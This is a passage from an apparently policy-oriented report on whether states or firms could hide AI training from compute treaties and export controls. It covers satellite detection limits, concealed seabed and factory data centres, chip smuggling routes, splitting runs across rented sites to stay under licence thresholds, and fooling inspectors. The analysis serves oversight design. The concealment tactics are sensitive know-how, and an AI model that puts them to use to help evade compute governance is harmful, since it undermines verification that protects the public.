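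The satellite limit is a limit on power, so the amount of compute a state could fit under it depends on how much power the hardware uses. *How to Catch a GPU* assumes 1 kilowatt per H100. Teague and colleagues allow about 1.5 kilowatts to cover the servers and network switches, so about 6,700 H100s would draw 10 megawatts. Nvidia's B200 does roughly 1.6 times as much work per watt as the H100, and each later generation will let a state fit more compute under the same limit.

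### How firm the 10-megawatt limit is

The limit is based on one test. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. But the sample included only four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one of those was a university cluster.

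The paper does not report how many larger sites the program was tested on, so it is unclear how strong the evidence from its perfect score is. If there were 20, a program that misses 14% of such sites would still have a one-in-20 chance of a perfect score. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true detection limit could lie anywhere in that range. The 6-megawatt sites in Scher and Thiergart's example of a dispersed project fall in this gap, and nobody has shown that satellites would miss them.

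Searching a country for a data centre is also harder than recognising one in a satellite image. If analysts scan a million large buildings with a program that wrongly flags one in 100, they will have 10,000 false alarms to check to find perhaps one covert site. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore treats satellites as a first filter, to be backed up by other evidence.

Inspectors could also check electricity records, because a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night. But a covert 10-megawatt site would be hard to distinguish from other large users of steady power. Researchers have estimated that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size, and the American government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. Inspectors would need to get the records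 from utilities that the suspect government may own, and a site with its own generators would not appear in them.

Other methods have similar weaknesses. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace. Intercepting network traffic reveals little about a single site, because the chips exchange gradients inside the building and the operator can disconnect the site from outside networks.

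Intelligence agencies may do better than Clymer did with public images. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its estimate rests on a single open analysis and that agencies may be able to find smaller sites. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that agencies develop and deploy their own means of monitoring AI compute, which suggests that it does not think they have done enough so far.

### Hiding places on land and under water

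The 10-megawatt limit is based on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide the site. A government that wants to hide a data centre can put it on the seabed, underground or inside a building that appears to have another purpose.

Teague and colleagues studied the seabed in most detail. They considered a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. Power and cooling would be manageable, since submarine cables routinely carry about a gigawatt and the sea takes away the heat. But nobody has built an underwater data centre close to this size. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, using 240 kilowatts. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, but Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial pods off Hainan that hold about 400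 servers each. A covert cluster would need 75 to 100 pods of 2 megawatts each, and nobody has verifiably put a pod that large under water.

Repairs are the main obstacle to hiding a large training cluster in sealed pods on the seabed. On land, technicians constantly unplug and reseat connectors, clean optical fibres and replace failed links, but they cannot do this inside a sealed pod. A state could install many spare links and accept long delays. It would also have to place the pods close together, because the optical cables normally used between racks reach only about 50 metres.

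Tight packing makes the waste heat easier to notice, but usually not by enough. Teague and colleagues estimate the slowest current that would keep the warming below a chosen level:

v = P / (c × ΔT × w × d)

Here v is the speed of the current, P the waste heat (200 megawatts), c the heat capacity of a cubic metre of seawater (4 million joules per degree), ΔT the warming (0.3°C), w the width of the cluster (100 metres) and d the depth of water that mixes (10 metres). These values give a speed of 0.17 metres per second. Coastal currents are usually faster, so the warming would stay below 0.3°C and natural variation in temperature would hide the site. Calm water is a worse choice. In a lake, even a 150-megawatt cluster spread over 300 metres would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when only the upper layer mixes.

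Underwater microphones are slightly more promising. The site's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating sensor might detect them from 5 to 20 kilometres away. At that range, the sensor would normally be inside the suspect state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same tone, so a monitor who detected it would still have to send an underwater vehicle with sonar to find out what was there.

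An underwater site is easiest to detect while the state is building it. Only 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, which require the same skill with pressure hulls as an underwater data centre. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay a large enough power cable. Radar satellites can track these ships even when their crews switch off the transponders. A state could avoid being caught this way by laying the cable before the treaty began, but it would still have to send ships for repairs.

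Teague and colleagues regard land as the more likely choice, though they discuss it only briefly. A government could dig out a mine or cavern under cover of ordinary mining, give it a separate power supply and send technicians in by lift. Ground sensors might pick up vibration from the cooling machinery, but someone has to place them near the site. They can therefore confirm a suspicion but are of little use in a search. Padding under the machinery could also prevent them from detecting the vibration.

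Hiding a data centre in an existing factory would be simpler still, because lorries already deliver equipment there and workers come and go without attracting attention. Cooling towers would also be a weaker clue, since they are suspicious only beside a building that seems too small to need them. In a plant of 20,000 square metres, 10,000 chips would take up a tenth of the floor, and nearly half of American commercial buildings that size have cooling towers. The power used by even 100,000 chips might look normal at an aluminium smelter, which can draw several hundred megawatts, although an unexplained fall in the smelter's metal output could reveal them.

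*How to Catch a GPU* is therefore cautious and does not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A competent government could probably hide a site at the lower end of that range if inspectors relied only on satellites. At the upper end, it would need a very convincing explanation for the power supply and would have to obtain 100,000 chips without anyone noticing they were missing.

### How many chips could go missing

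*How to Catch a GPU* puts a rough ceiling of about a million chips on the largest hidden cluster, based on Epoch AI's count of the world's advanced AI chips. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the companies, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. The ceiling is the paper's prediction of how many chips would stay unaccounted for after investigators traced much of this remainder.

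The ceiling is too high in one respect, because it assumes that a single government holds every untraced chip in the world, but it may be too low in others. Epoch AI can name the owners of 78% of the chips, but its public search for large data centres found the buildings that house only 15%. The search did not try to cover smaller data centres. A company that answers to a cooperative government will tell inspectors where its chips are, but a cheating government could order a company to keep chips on its books and send them elsewhere. Those chips would count as traced until someone inspected them. Smuggled chips are another possible source. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts them at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents for China by the end of 2025.

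A state would have to stockpile chips for a hidden data centre before the treaty begins. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory after that, the stockpile can only shrink as chips wear out. The dangerous period is therefore the year or two of negotiation beforehand, when a government expects the treaty but nobody yet has the right to count its chips.

The AI Futures Project focused its estimate of a covert state project on that period. Its scenario *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, an agreement under which the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each can inspect. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* post on further research quotes the central estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal and both sides acted competently, it could hold 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) when the deal began,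 without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

The median is so high partly because the scenario's world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029. The same shares of today's 20.2 million chips would be between 20,000 and 280,000. That range is close to MIRI's guess that 10,000 to 500,000 would escape monitoring, so the two groups disagree less about a state's ability to cheat than it appears from their numbers.

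Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author also wrote some of the scenario, outlines how inspectors would find the giant data centres by their size and power use, then trace the other chips through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC. The project expects this to locate 98.5% of existing chips. That figure rests on a series of judgements about how well each step would work, since no government has tried such a count.

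### Whether a hidden 1% would be dangerous

A project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would pass 10^26 FLOP in two days and 10^27 in less than three weeks, so Plan A relies on keeping cheats far behind everyone else rather than below a training threshold. The AI Futures Project's main fear is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) estimates that a project with a tenth of the compute would go through this process six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

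If the same rule applies to the next tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the compute would be 36 times slower. A change that took the leading projects four months would take the covert project 12 years, or between 4 and 21 years using the ends of Larsen's interval. The four months is only an illustration, but the result is consistent with Astral Codex Ten's report that it would take more than a decade for the hidden chips to give China a decisive advantage.

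This reassurance applies only to a treaty that, like Plan A, lets legal projects keep growing. A hidden data centre would be a much more serious threat under MIRI's proposal, because all legal projects would stop and a covert project with 100,000 chips could overtake them even if it progressed slowly.

Larsen acknowledges that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Some readers thought the estimate underrated the danger. One pointed out that 1.5 million H100s can perform at least 1.5 million petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations), and argued that a human brain needs only one. The covert project would then already have enough hardware for a very large number of human-level minds and lack only the right algorithm. The team replied that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects, which is why Plan A allows compute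 to grow while holding back better algorithms. They added that the 1.5 million figure does not account for the chance that the United States discovers the covert project later.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a related worry that open publication might lead to a learning method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Another commenter replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. That dependence supports the estimate only if it lasts as long as the treaty. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, no agreement between distrustful states will work, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

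A longer critique of the AI Futures Project's plan questions whether states would know when to act, but does not dispute the estimate. Radar can show that a rival has launched missiles, but evidence of dangerous AI would be more like the judgment of a panel of experts who often disagree. This problem would be acute with a covert data centre, since the evidence might be an unusual chiller plant and a few thousand missing chips. Governments have faced similar uncertainty about secret nuclear sites.

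### What covert nuclear sites suggest

Four well-documented cases show how long a state can hide an industrial weapons project from inspectors and what tends to expose it. The start dates are approximate.

| Project | Work began | Exposed | Time | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | Defeat in war, a defector, intrusive inspections |
| Natanz, Iran | 2000 | 2002 | 2 years | An exile group, and probably foreign intelligence before it |
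| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Photographs from inside the building |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 | 2009 | 3 years | Western intelligence agencies |

Iraq hid its nuclear programme best, and did so under inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the declared nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and did not learn of secret work elsewhere on the site. At Tarmiya, Iraq enriched uranium with large electromagnets, a method that used so much electricity that most other countries had given it up. A buried cable brought the power from a substation several kilometres away, so the plant did not look like a heavy user of electricity. The American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list when the Gulf War began, but inspectors later found that the programme had more than 20.

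Syria hid its nuclear reactor at Al Kibar behind false walls and a false roof. It planned to cool the reactor with river water through buried pipes, so there was no cooling tower, which satellite analysts look for. American analysts noticed the building in satellite images about two years before they knew what it was. Israel obtained photographs of the interior in 2007 and bombed the building that September.

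Iran built Natanz partly underground and Fordow inside a mountain near Qom. An Iranian exile group announced the existence of Natanz in August 2002, though American agencies had probably found it already. Iran declared Fordow to the IAEA in September 2009, apparently because it had learned that Western governments knew about it. Western leaders announced the discovery a few days later.

In all four cases the buildings were visible from above, but satellite images alone did not establish what was inside. Defectors, stolen photographs or inspectors on the ground provided the confirmation. A covert data centre would probably also be visible from above, and confirming its purpose would require similar evidence. Iraq and Syria also show that a government with far less money than China or the United States can disguise power and cooling, which open research uses to find data centres.

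The comparison may overstate how well inspectors can find secret sites, because it includes only projects that somebody found. Nuclear plants also take years to build, and Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar were still unfinished when other governments exposed them. Data centres can be built much faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI put 100,000 Nvidia chips into a disused appliance factory in Memphis in about four months. If a state took a year to equip a secret site with 10,000 chips, and other governments took as long to find it as they did Natanz, the site would have performed about 1.3×10^26 FLOP before it was discovered. If they took as long as they did to find Al Kibar, the total would be over 6×10^26 FLOP.

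Radioactive material also leaves traces that computing does not. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found particles of enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had extensively renovated it before letting them take samples. They later found uranium particles at Al Kibar after Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. A government that expected inspectors at a covert data centre could wipe the chips and truck them away, though the empty hall would still have a suspiciously large power connection. It could keep the trained model on a few disk drives, with copies elsewhere.

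Inspectors are better placed to monitor the supply of chips. A state can mine uranium and, with some foreign parts, build its own centrifuges in ordinary workshops, but it cannot yet make the best AI chips in secret. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, three companies make the high-speed memory these chips need, one company makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors. A covert chip factory would be far larger and more complex than the data centre it supplied. China's own chip industry makes it harder to count chips, but its factories are big and few, so inspectors could watch them.

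A secret stock of chips also loses value over time, whereas uranium enriched in 1990 would still work in a bomb today. At today's rate of improvement, the legal projects will get nearly five times as much computation for their money after five years, while the covert project will still have its old chips. The chips would lose value much more slowly under MIRI's treaty, which would slow hardware progress sharply. Under any treaty, a covert project could do more with its old chips if it learned of better algorithms.

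### What splitting would add

If the treaty limit is about 10^26 FLOP or lower, a capable state would gain very little by splitting the training across sites, because one disguised site of 10,000 chips can do the work in a year. The choice is harder for a government that wants the equivalent of 100,000 chips. The next table uses Epoch AI's rule for the overhead of splitting. The staff numbers are illustrative assumptions, and the last column assumes that each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the project in a year.

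| Sites | Chips at each | Total chips | Power at each | Staff | Chance of a year without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 200 | 82% |
| 4 | 33,000 | 131,000 | 33 megawatts | 300 | 74% |
| 18 | 9,800 | 176,000 | 10 megawatts | 450 | 64% |
| 305 | 1,000 | 305,000 | 1 megawatt | 1,525 | 22% |
| 5,330 | 100 | 533,000 | 0.1 megawatts | 5,330 | 0.5% |

To keep each site just below the satellite limit, the state would need 18 sites and 76% more chips. Shrinking the sites until they resemble supermarkets would triple the number of chips and make a leak likely within a year. The smallest sites would be almost invisible from the air, but they would require more chips than the upper end of MIRI's guess for the world's unmonitored stock. The last two rows probably understate the chips needed, because Epoch AI's rule is too optimistic about runs on very many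 sites with standard tools.

At a leak rate of 1 in 10,000, which a police state might achieve, the chance of a year without a leak would be 98% for one site and 86% for 305 sites. Iraq kept most of its 20-odd sites secret for years, which suggests that a harsh enough government can hide a programme of that size. However, that secrecy ended after Iraq was defeated and an insider defected, and inspectors who gained access to one site soon learned about others.

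Splitting a data centre across sites also creates a new signal, because the sites have to exchange updates over an outside connection. A government could send these brief exchanges over military fibre that already carries encrypted data. An intelligence agency that saw only this traffic would probably not recognise it. But if the agency had already found one site, it could follow the connection to look for the next.

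The most attractive compromise may be a handful of large sites. Four factories with 33,000 chips each would need only about a third more hardware than one site, and each would draw 33 megawatts, which is easier to explain than the 100 megawatts a single site would draw. Satellites can usually find sites of this size, so the state would have to disguise them. Using several sites would also give some protection against attack. Israel ended Syria's reactor project with one raid, but a state that lost one of four factories would keep most of its chips, provided the attackers did not know about the other three.

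A state might also disperse its chips without splitting any training run. A covert project would use much of its compute for experiments, for running finished models and for trying out many smaller designs, and separate sites can do this work with almost no contact. Only the largest training runs need the chips to work together on one model. If the government could hide 10,000 to 30,000 chips in its biggest factory, it could do those runs there and use the other sites for everything else. Distributed training would then be worthwhile only if the state wanted a larger model than that factory could train in the time the state was willing to wait.

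## Sanctioned states, smuggled chips and rented foreign computing

A state needs chips to run a hidden data centre, and American export controls make them hard for some states to get. The strictest rules apply to 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists all 22). People in these countries can still use advanced chips by smuggling them in or renting time on chips abroad.

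Whether distributed training matters much to sanctioned states is disputed. Some argue that smuggled chips arrive in small lots and rented chips sit in other people's buildings, so a state may need low-communication training to use them on one model. Others argue that a government can move its smuggled chips into one building. The second argument is stronger for smuggled chips, but since November 2026 an American rule has given sanctioned users a reason to split training runs on rented ones.

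### How many chips smugglers have brought to China

Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's total. Epoch AI reached the range by estimating the number in two ways.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI added up the chips allegedly smuggled according to indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

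The second estimate is based on the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by what each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000 chips), then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gives a median of 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first.

The wide range mostly reflects uncertainty about how much smuggling goes undetected. Two other estimates are broadly similar, but they provide less support than they seem to because the three are not independent. The Center for a New American Security's estimate inspired Epoch AI's dealer model, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built the other estimate on the Center's work.

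Smuggling seems to have grown much faster than specialists expected. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) thought only hundreds of restricted chips would reach China that year. They forecast that a deliberate large-scale effort could bring in 5,500 in 2025, with a 95% range of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000, about 50 times that forecast and above the top of its range.

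### How the chips travel

Grunewald and Aird described two routes that smugglers might use, and recent cases resemble both. Smugglers could set up many shell companies that each place small orders with distributors, or a few real cloud companies that buy in bulk and send most of the chips on to China.

The Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. In the largest, prosecutors allege that three men sold $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and that at least $510 million of them went on to China (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). A broker pleaded guilty in November. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

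The indictment suggests that even on-site inspections can fail. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), prosecutors say that inspectors saw dummy servers after the real ones had left for China. They also say that a recording shows people using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a US government inspection. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels could therefore miss a large diversion. It would be much harder to fool an inspector who checks that each server works.

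Smaller cases involve simpler methods. Hao Global, a shell company in Texas, shipped Nvidia chips abroad labelled as "adapter modules". Dennis puts the value of its exports and attempted exports at $160 million. Epoch AI attributes 1,776 H100s that probably reached China to the scheme. Those chips alone could train a model past the EU's training-compute threshold in less than six months.

Trade and procurement records show purchases on a much smaller scale. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into larger contracts. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, together worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023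 and 2025. At the price the universities paid, the average shipment would have held about nine chips, roughly one server's worth.

These records cover only a few hundred chips, too few to test Epoch AI's total. C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips named in the documents. The records are more useful as evidence about buyers. Two alleged schemes, involving Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of diversions, but the chips then seem to end up with many owners. One Chinese dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

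### What the smuggled stock could train

A single project running all 660,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days would perform about 2×10^27 FLOP (660,000 × 4×10^14 × 7.8 million seconds). That is 20 times California's threshold and twice the training limit in the most permissive treaty proposals.

No single project is likely to hold all the smuggled chips. They span several generations and were brought in over several years for buyers with their own uses for them, including universities and, in one reported $120 million order, a maker of electrical appliances. Many of the chips probably run finished models for customers. To use them all, a project would have to persuade or force hundreds of owners to stop their current work.

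Low-communication training would let the owners pool their chips while each kept its own. The table uses Epoch AI's rule to estimate how much computing would be wasted if the whole median stock were split into groups of various sizes.

| How owners hold the 660,000 chips | Sites | Compute penalty | Useful FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 1 | None | 2.1×10^27 |
| Lots of 10,000 | 66 | 2.3 times | 9×10^26 |
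| Lots of 2,000 | 330 | 3.1 times | 7×10^26 |
| Lots of 250 | 2,640 | 4.6 times | 4×10^26 |

Even in lots of 250, the chips would reach about four times California's threshold. But the table's lower rows probably understate the waste, and the table assumes chips of equal speed and perfect cooperation.

A government that can obtain the chips could more simply move them by lorry to one building. It would then need 32 lots of 250 chips to perform 10^26 useful FLOP in a year, compared with 74 lots if it left them where they were, and it would have to deal with fewer owners. The government might not need to collect separate lots at all, because Epoch AI's list includes one alleged diversion of about 10,000 H100s, which would be enough for the whole run.

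When the chips have many owners, low-communication training is therefore more useful to a group of companies that want to cooperate than to a state that can give orders. The method might also help a state that lacks a site with enough power or does not want to interrupt the chips' other work for long.

### Breaking export controls without hiding a run

A country can break export controls without evading any oversight of training. Export controls restrict who may have the chips, whereas training thresholds and treaties govern what the owner does with them. A smuggler has to hide the purchase and shipment, but once the chips are in China, which has no compute threshold, the owner has no legal reason to split a training run. The owner may still want to hide where the chips came from, but can do that without hiding the model.

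A state can also use legally bought chips for a training run that a treaty forbids. It would have to hide the run, and perhaps the building, but not the purchase.

The two kinds of evasion would overlap if governments agreed a treaty. Smuggled chips are missing from the sales records that inspectors would use to count a country's stock, so a state could hold them back for a secret project. If a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the stock stayed hidden, that would be 66,000 H100-equivalents, well within MIRI's range for chips that would escape monitoring. To hide them in one building, the state would also have to disguise their power use and cooling, and its record of smuggling is little evidence that it could.

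### Renting chips abroad

A sanctioned user can also use chips abroad without importing them. As Lennart Heim put it in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, "you can dial in remotely". A Chinese company can rent computing from a data centre in Malaysia, send its code and data over the internet, train the model there and download the result. A model with 700 billion parameters takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

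Renting foreign computing was mostly legal for years. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency in charge of export controls, decided in 2009 that selling computing time was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent restricted chips from someone else, although it needed a licence to buy them, even for a subsidiary abroad, as BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance in May. Broader American sanctions forbid most services to Iran and North Korea, so they had less freedom to rent.

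Nobody has published a reliable total for how much computing sanctioned users rent, and BIS gave no figure when it announced its new rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Megaspeed's imports give an idea of the possible scale. The company rents chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and that Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them. American, Singaporean and Malaysian authorities are investigating whether the rest went to China.

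The 86,000 chips that stayed in place may matter as much as the missing 50,000. If each was at least as fast as an H100, a customer renting all of them could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month without smuggling chips or splitting its training run.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in one of the 22 embargoed countries or Macau. The same applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies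 that file monthly reports (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. Perkins Coie equates 790 million units with about 50,000 high-end chips, so the limit is about 760 chips. In a year, 760 H100s would perform just under 10^25 FLOP. A single year-long rental just below the limit would therefore provide enough compute to cross the threshold for MIRI's proposed training ban, but not the EU's threshold.

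This gives a sanctioned customer a clear reason to split a run. By Epoch AI's rule, a customer who rented just under 760 chips from each of 19 unrelated data centres could perform 10^26 useful FLOP in a year. At $2 per chip-hour, the split run would cost about $250 million, compared with $139 million for a run at one site. A large Chinese company could afford the extra $110 million, but it would also have to find 19 willing suppliers.

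BIS seems to have anticipated part of this. It counts computing across "linked data centers" as well as at single sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud company therefore cannot avoid the limit by spreading one customer over its own sites. It is much less clear whether the limit applies when the customer links the sites, as in compute structuring. BIS could argue that the run links the 19 suppliers' data centres, but it would also have to show that the suppliers knew. American export law can treat ignoring a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier that ignored obvious warning signs would still be at risk.

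Congress may give BIS firmer authority over remote access. The Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate it directly, passed the House 369 to 22 in January (CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026)). The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). For now, BIS controls what happens to the chips, which gives it leverage over cloud companies that want to buy more.

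### What know-your-customer checks catch

American rules increasingly depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. Since January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has required the final recipient of chips under some licences to screen its remote users. The applicant must also list any users from eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The November rule also requires checks for direct or indirect ownership by anyone in an embargoed country.

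These checks work well on customers that use their real names. A large Chinese AI company that wants 10,000 chips would struggle to hide its identity for long, because it has published accounts, known staff and an established business. The checks also give an honest provider a reason to refuse a suspicious order, and create a record that investigators can use afterwards.

A customer with a convincing front company is harder to catch. Janford Realtor, an alleged smuggling front, was supposedly an estate agency in Florida, but prosecutors say it never completed a property deal, which a careful check should have exposed. Ownership can be much harder to trace, as it was with Megaspeed, even though the company had imported $4.6 billion worth of hardware and attracted the attention of several governments. C4ADS found that it had a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

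Checks fail when the provider is part of the scheme, as in Grunewald and Aird's scenario of a cloud company set up as a front. They also don't reveal what an approved customer is doing. The November rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what an online shopper sees. A social media company could rent thousands of chips for that purpose and train a large language model on some of them. The provider would notice only if it monitored the chips' activity.

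Splitting a run across providers makes these weaknesses worse unless someone combines the providers' information. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). If several companies reported customers with similar owners or payment details, officials might notice a pattern that no provider could see alone.

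### China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

The four best-known sanctioned states have very different resources. The electricity and economic output figures below are rounded and date from the mid-2020s, and those for North Korea are estimates from outside the country.

| Country | Electricity generated in a year | Annual economic output | AI chips | Experience with large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
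| China | 10,000 terawatt-hours | $19 trillion | About 2 million H100-equivalents | Trains the best open-weight models |
| Russia | 1,200 terawatt-hours | $2 trillion | At least 1,200 H100-equivalents, perhaps 10,000 | Several companies have trained their own |
| Iran | 380 terawatt-hours | $400 billion | Unclear | Limited |
| North Korea | 25 terawatt-hours | $30 billion | Unclear | Research papers, but no large model announced |

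Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only China. Any chips in the other three countries are presumably among the 3.36 million that it attributes to smaller firms and unknown owners, so readers can't tell from its figures whether one of these countries has a few hundred chips or tens of thousands.

China is the only one of the four that could plausibly train a model that competes with the best. It has plenty of electricity and skilled researchers, and smuggled chips make up only about a third of its compute. If smuggling stopped, China could still exceed every legal threshold with its remaining chips.

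Russia has a much smaller known stock. In 2021 the technology company Yandex announced three supercomputers with a total of 3,776 Nvidia A100 chips, equal to about 1,200 H100s by Epoch AI's conversion. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia in five months. Each server can hold eight AI chips, so the shipments may have contained almost 8,900 chips. If one project got all of these chips and they matched the H100, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 11 months in one building. Russia also has people who could run such a project, though many of its programmers left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

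Iran's public projects have been modest. Its Simorgh supercomputer, which opened in 2021, was about as fast as one server with eight H100s at the arithmetic that scientific supercomputers use. Frequent power cuts would make a large data centre unpopular and unreliable, although a military site could probably get priority for electricity. Iran has good engineering universities, but many of their graduates emigrate.

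North Korea is poor, but it may have enough money for a training run. The FBI blames it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and a sixth of that would pay for the 19 rentals described above. A site with 10,000 chips would use less than 0.4% of the country's electricity supply, so power is a less serious obstacle than it seems. Inexperience is probably the greater problem. North Korea has skilled hackers and programmers, but a run across 19 data centres would be difficult even for a company that had already trained large models.

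Renting chips abroad would suit Iran and North Korea because the computing takes place in a country with a better power supply and nobody has to ship hardware across a hostile border. They would have to rent under false names. North Korea has practice at this, having placed many IT workers in foreign companies under stolen or invented identities. Several small rentals would attract less scrutiny than one big one, so these two states could benefit more than China or Russia from splitting a training run. Adapting a Chinese open-weight model would be cheaper than training a new one and need much less skill.

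## Large AI firms and the temptation to under-report

Large AI firms can get chips without smugglers or front companies. Apart from a few states, they have the most hardware and the most experience training large models, so nobody disputes that they could split a training run and hide part of it. Sources disagree about whether they would want to. Hyperdimensional sees little danger of a leading company concealing its compute, and Rahman thinks the extra cost deters firms for now. Researchers at the AI Futures Project expect strong pressure to cheat once a rule slows companies down. Both sides could be right, because a firm's motive to cheat depends mostly on what the rule demands.

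### Training across sites in the open

Leading developers already train models across several sites and disclose it. Besides GPT-4.5, Kryś and colleagues list Google's Gemini 1.5 as a model trained in more than one data centre. Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia has tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*.

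Large AI firms have a reason to distribute training across several smaller sites, because they may get electricity sooner that way. In the United States, a request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid takes over 55 months to process. Epoch AI worked out how a run of 5×10^28 FLOP could use 10 gigawatts of spare capacity at 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States. The sites would exchange gradients after every step over 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Each exchange would take about a quarter of a second, compared with about five seconds of computing per step. Training would take at most 5% longer, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

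In such a run the copies of the model stay synchronized, so the firm avoids most of the waste that DiLoCo causes. But this method is conspicuous, because the firm has to bury fibre along major highways and get permits in several states. To keep the run secret, the firm would have to use low-communication training over ordinary connections and accept that waste.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus wherever they can get the power, because a single site is simpler to run. Microsoft nevertheless plans to link data centres in several regions for training.

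### What a firm could gain

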